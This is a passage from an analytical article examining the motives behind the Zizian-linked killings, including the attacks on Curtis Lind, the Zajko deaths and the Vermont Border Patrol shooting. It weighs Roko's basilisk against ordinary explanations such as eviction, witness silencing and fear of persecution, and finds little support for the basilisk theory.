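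But LaSota could have come to her view about refusing threats without a basilisk. Her 2016 thought about deterrence arose from an argument with someone she knew. In another blog post, about a quarrel with a housemate, she wrote that she felt duty-bound not to let him benefit from aggression meant to drive her out of her home.

Danielson, who lived with LaSota in 2020 and 2021, gave other reasons for the hardening of LaSota's views, including a loss of trust in the rationalists, the response to the 2019 protest, death threats and the horror of factory farming. Danielson also blamed Emma Borhanian for the idea that any moral flaw shows a person will eventually become wholly evil. Danielson did not list basilisks as a cause. Danielson was defending an old friend, and argued that LaSota's beliefs, properly understood, contradict the killings. A commenter replied by citing LaSota's advice not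 to trust anyone over 30 "with a kill count of 0".

Establishing the connection would require a passage in which LaSota said that the AIs' threat first led her to resolve never to yield, and that she later extended this rule to landlords or the police. The closest is her comment about eternal suffering, where she wrote that what people do under such a threat "has immediate consequences in this world". But she offered her defiance there as proof that she was good, and did not say that her rule came from it. Even if it did, she would have reached the rule by deciding to defy the basilisk, not by doing what it demanded.

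## What is known of the motive for each killing

Prosecutors have charged five people with murder: Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham over the 2022 attack on Curtis Lind, Maximilian Snyder over Lind's death, Michelle Zajko over her parents' deaths, and Teresa Youngblut over David Maland's. None of the five has stood trial yet. Neither the prosecution nor the defense mentions Roko's basilisk in the charges and filings that news outlets have described. Evidence that the basilisk was a motive therefore has to come from other statements by the accused and from whether the killings fit what the idea implies people should do.

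### The attack on Lind in 2022

Lind's dispute with his tenants was about rent. They allegedly stopped paying during the COVID-19 pandemic, and he sued. He won a judgment of about $60,000, and the eviction was days away at the time of the attack. After one tenant allegedly brandished a knife at him during the dispute, he started carrying a pistol.

Prosecutors allege that Dao and Leatham lured Lind to the lot and attacked him with knives and a sword, according to the Vermont news site VTDigger. Prosecutors identify Dao as one of the tenants Lind was trying to remove. Lind, who was 80, said the tenants had called him over to fix a water leak. The attack took place on 15 November 2022, the third anniversary of the protest against CFAR, though some accounts date it two days earlier. Lind had no known part in the dispute with CFAR.

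In a rival account, Lind attacked his tenants. Officials rejected that account when they decided he had shot Emma Borhanian in self-defence, but no jury has considered it yet, and Lind can no longer testify. Dao's lawyer told the Associated Press that Dao is not guilty, as WHYY reported.

The eviction explains why the attackers would have chosen Lind, and why in that week. It doesn't explain why they would have attacked him with a sword, since very few evicted tenants try to kill their landlord. Some further belief or fear may have made the difference. Leatham expressed one in February 2025, when she appeared in court by video link and chanted that the case was "a show trial to coordinate the genocide of transgender people" (Open Vallejo, *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence*, 2025). She was talking about the prosecution, after more than two years in jail,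 so the remark is weak evidence of what she thought when Lind was attacked.

A judge suspended the proceedings against Dao in December 2025 over competency and medical problems. Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025) called the Zizians an "anti-AI group", but this is the reporter's label and isn't part of the charges. If accurate, it would count against the basilisk as a motive, because the basilisk gives people a reason to help build AI. In October 2026 a judge added attempted escape to the charges against one of the two defendants, and the trial is due to start in January 2027.

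### The killing of Lind in 2025

Lind's killing is the only one for which prosecutors have included a clear motive in the charges. They allege that Snyder lay in wait for Lind and stabbed him to stop him testifying against Dao and Leatham, as Bauman reported for Open Vallejo. Snyder could face the death penalty. He has pleaded not guilty, as Lacy reported in *A Zizian follower pleads not guilty to murdering Vallejo landlord*, and is awaiting trial.

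Lind was the only eyewitness who could help convict the pair, according to SFist's *Suspect in Vallejo murder distances himself from Zizian cult* (2025). He died a day after the district attorney made a statement about his coming testimony. The statement probably didn't prompt the attack, because witnesses described seeing Snyder near Lind's home for days beforehand. But the trial was set for April, less than three months away.

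Revenge for Borhanian's death would also explain the choice of Lind. It explains the timing less well, since anyone who wanted revenge had already had two years to take it. The two motives are compatible, and both concern the earlier attack.

### Snyder's letter to Yudkowsky

In February 2025 Snyder dictated a letter of about 1,500 words to the San Francisco Chronicle over a jail phone. He addressed it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, called himself one of Yudkowsky's "students", and begged him to have "a crisis of faith about whether animals are people".

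SFist quoted much of the letter. In it, Snyder mainly argues that animals are people and that seeing this is "critical to saving the world". He wrote that if Yudkowsky had seen it earlier, Yudkowsky would have been more pessimistic about humanity and "avoided starting the AI arms race". Snyder presumably meant that a species capable of treating animals the way humans do should not be encouraged to build a powerful AI. He admitted that he had been slow to become a vegan himself, and had "fought a rear guard retreat against the truth".

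The quoted passages don't mention the basilisk or any future AI that threatens or punishes people. What Snyder wrote about AI is also evidence against the claim. He blamed Yudkowsky for speeding up AI development, whereas Roko's AI would punish people for failing to help create it. This isn't quite decisive, because Roko's AI is benevolent, and a believer could regret an arms race that seemed likely to produce a hostile one. But Snyder had a large audience and could have chosen any subject, and he talked about animals and the survival of the world.

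He did not use them to explain Lind's death. He refused to tell the Chronicle why he had killed Lind, if he had, or whether anyone had told him to. He also swore that he was not one of LaSota's friends and that, as far as he knew, neither she nor they endorsed him. That may be true, but he has an obvious reason to say it. He had no known connection to Lind's property, so the motive prosecutors allege depends on his caring what happened to Dao and Leatham.

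Yudkowsky declined to read the letter. "Audience should not be a reward for crime," he told the Chronicle.

### The deaths of Richard and Rita Zajko

Michelle Zajko has faced charges of murder, burglary and conspiracy since June 2026. District attorney Tanner Rouse said she had not acted alone, and that if she did not pull the trigger "she was certainly aligned with those who did", according to ABC News. He also said the long investigation had produced no "smoking gun", according to *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged With Murdering* (Barmann, 2026).

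Rouse described a family rift without quite calling it the motive. Zajko had been estranged from her parents for about a year. On 31 December 2022, Zajko's thirtieth birthday, her mother texted to say she was sorry about the rift, and Zajko did not answer. A few hours later, at least two people entered her parents' house. A neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a car pulling up and a voice shouting "Mom!"

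An apology would not usually provoke a murder, so the rift can be at most part of the explanation. Ideology might have played a part if the family fell out over Zajko's beliefs or her new friends, but Rouse's reported remarks do not cover the cause of the rift. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Zajko and LaSota had grown close in 2022 through grief over Borhanian's death and a "desire for justice". That would give Zajko a reason to hate Lind, who was on the other side of the country, but not to kill her own parents.

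Zajko denies any part in the deaths. In court filings she suggested that her father might have killed her mother and then himself, which is hard to reconcile with Rouse's account of people entering the house.

### The shootout in Vermont

Federal agents had watched Youngblut and Ophelia Bauckholt on and off for about a week before the shooting. A hotel employee had reported that they wore black tactical clothing and that one was carrying a gun. The pair told agents they were in Vermont to buy property. On 20 January 2025 Maland stopped their car for an immigration check because a government database appeared to show, wrongly, that Bauckholt, a German citizen, had an expired visa.

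Prosecutors allege that Youngblut got out of the car and opened fire without provocation, according to PinkNews' *Who are the Zizians* (2025), but that allegation does not explain why. Investigators found ammunition, night-vision equipment and walkie-talkies in the car, along with phones wrapped in foil, apparently to prevent tracking. The two seem to have been prepared for trouble, but the Border Patrol chose the time and place of the stop, and nothing suggests that the pair had singled out Maland.

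Youngblut has pleaded not guilty. Zajko, whom prosecutors accuse of supplying the guns, has given the most detailed alternative account. She claimed in a Maryland court filing that agents had murdered Bauckholt and were framing Youngblut, and that the authorities had arrested her group to keep its members from saying so. She blamed a culture of impunity among federal agents and did not mention AI in the passages WHYY quoted.

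Federal prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. In early 2026, the judge suspended the deadlines for pretrial motions. In September, the judge held the first hearing in more than a year, which dealt with the exchange of evidence. That evidence will include material from investigations of other people in several jurisdictions, so documents relevant to motive may still emerge.

### LaSota's position and what former associates say

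No prosecutor has charged LaSota with a killing. In her federal case, a grand jury indicted her in June 2025 only for possessing firearms and ammunition as a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison. She pleaded not guilty and argued that the charge violates her constitutional right to bear arms. In March 2026 her lawyer asked for a competency evaluation because she could not follow the proceedings and had accused the judge of belonging to an organised crime ring. By November, Fenton reported, she was set to represent herself.

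The Zizians' leader has said little in public about the deaths. At a Maryland bail hearing in February 2025, she said that she had done nothing wrong and that getting vegan food was "more important than whatever this hearing is", according to SFist's *Leader of Zizians group speaks out in court pleading for vegan food* (2025).

People who knew LaSota disagree about her influence. Anna Salamon of CFAR told NBC News that many young people would have had decent lives if they had not run into the network around LaSota. Gwen Danielson, who was arrested with LaSota at the 2019 protest, suspects that LaSota was "the moderate in that circle" and holds Borhanian and Zajko mainly responsible. Danielson calls Lind a friend and "minor mentor" and says no acceptable theory of justice could support his killing. Borhanian died in the first incident, so she could have affected the later ones only through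 ideas she left behind.

Danielson's knowledge of the group is limited to its earlier years. Both the LessWrong post and an April 2026 interview with Rolling Stone include Danielson's description of breaking with the group in 2022, before the attack on Lind. Danielson also said that they did not know most of the people in the later cases. One LessWrong moderator found the post misleading in places.

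Danielson is a better witness to life in the group. After leaving, Danielson moved to a small town and at first hid an "extreme distrust of nonvegans" in order to survive. The distrust faded as meat eaters kept being kind for no selfish reason Danielson could find. This suggests that isolation had sustained the group's bleakest beliefs in at least one member. Danielson doesn't describe anyone acting out of fear of a future AI.

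### What the basilisk would predict

Several of the people involved were well placed to provide the money or research that Roko's argument calls for. Bauckholt had worked as a quantitative trader in New York, a job that could have paid for large donations, but she reportedly left it in 2023. Snyder wrote that he had won a prize from the AI Alignment Awards for a proof. Those who died or went to prison could no longer make such contributions.

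If belief in Roko's basilisk led to violence, the natural targets would be people who were holding AI back, but none of the six who died is known to have done that.

Nor did the deaths do anything to save the world, so defiance of LaSota's coalition of hostile AIs doesn't explain them either.

None of the defendants is reported to have said anything like "we killed to remove obstacles to saving the world." A defender of the basilisk theory could still argue that this was the motive, and that the tenants needed somewhere to live while they did that work and Lind was about to evict them. But the same argument would cover any crime a believer might commit for convenience, so the choice of victims would not be evidence for the theory.

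### How the other explanations compare

The table rates how well each explanation accounts for the choice of victim and the timing. The ratings are judgments based on allegations that no jury has tested.

| Explanation | Attack on Lind, 2022 | The Zajkos, 2022 | Lind, 2025 | Maland, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and eviction | Strong | None | Weak | None |
| Silencing a witness | None | None | Strong | None |
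| Family conflict | None | Partial | None | None |
| Refusing to yield to threats | Good | Poor | Poor | Good |
| A charismatic leader | Possible | Possible | Possible | Weak |
| Isolation and fear of persecution | Partial | Weak | Partial | Good |
| Roko's basilisk | None | None | None | None |

Money, the coming trial and the family rift each fit one case and have almost no bearing on the others. That is a problem only if the killings had a single cause, and the differences between the victims give little reason to think they did. These ordinary motives also identify only a grievance or an advantage, and most people with the same grievance would not kill. The broader explanations have to explain why someone did in these cases.

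One problem with the idea of a charismatic leader is that it can be made to fit nearly everything. LaSota lived on Lind's lot and was staying at the same Pennsylvania hotel as Zajko weeks after the Zajkos died. Authorities have suggested that Youngblut and Bauckholt may have been in phone contact with her. The Chronicle reported that she encouraged Dao to escape in a recorded jail call, the most direct sign of influence over any of the accused. But encouraging an escape is very different from ordering a murder, and there is no time to give orders during a traffic stop. A contributor to *Thread for Sense-Making on Recent Murders and How to Sanely Respond*, a LessWrong discussion, thought it clear that members of the inner group were talking and coordinating in some way, but did not know how organised they were.

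Fear of persecution has better support in the defendants' own words. Leatham spoke of genocide, and Zajko of a "tyrannical regime". But both were in jail by then, and being prosecuted can itself produce such beliefs. The foil around the phones in Vermont is stronger evidence, because Youngblut and Bauckholt were still free at the time. Someone who already expected the state to come for her might mistake a routine stop for an attack. A friend of the defendants with the same fear could have seen Lind's testimony as part of an unjust trial and wanted to prevent it. The fear offers no evident reason to kill a retired couple who wanted to make peace with their daughter.

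LaSota's doctrine of never yielding to a threat comes closest to explaining why a dispute would turn violent. An eviction and an armed stop are both demands backed by force, and a person who followed the doctrine would fight even when she was sure to lose. The doctrine explains much less about the other two killings. Rita Zajko's last message was an apology and contained no demand to refuse. The wish to prevent testimony could explain the stabbing of a witness before a trial, without any unusual decision theory.

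Even where the doctrine fits a killing, there is little evidence that the accused believed it. Leatham lived with LaSota during the years when LaSota's views were hardening and almost certainly knew of the doctrine. Youngblut's link to it is that Youngblut knew people in LaSota's circle and allegedly decided to shoot, a decision that panic would explain just as well.
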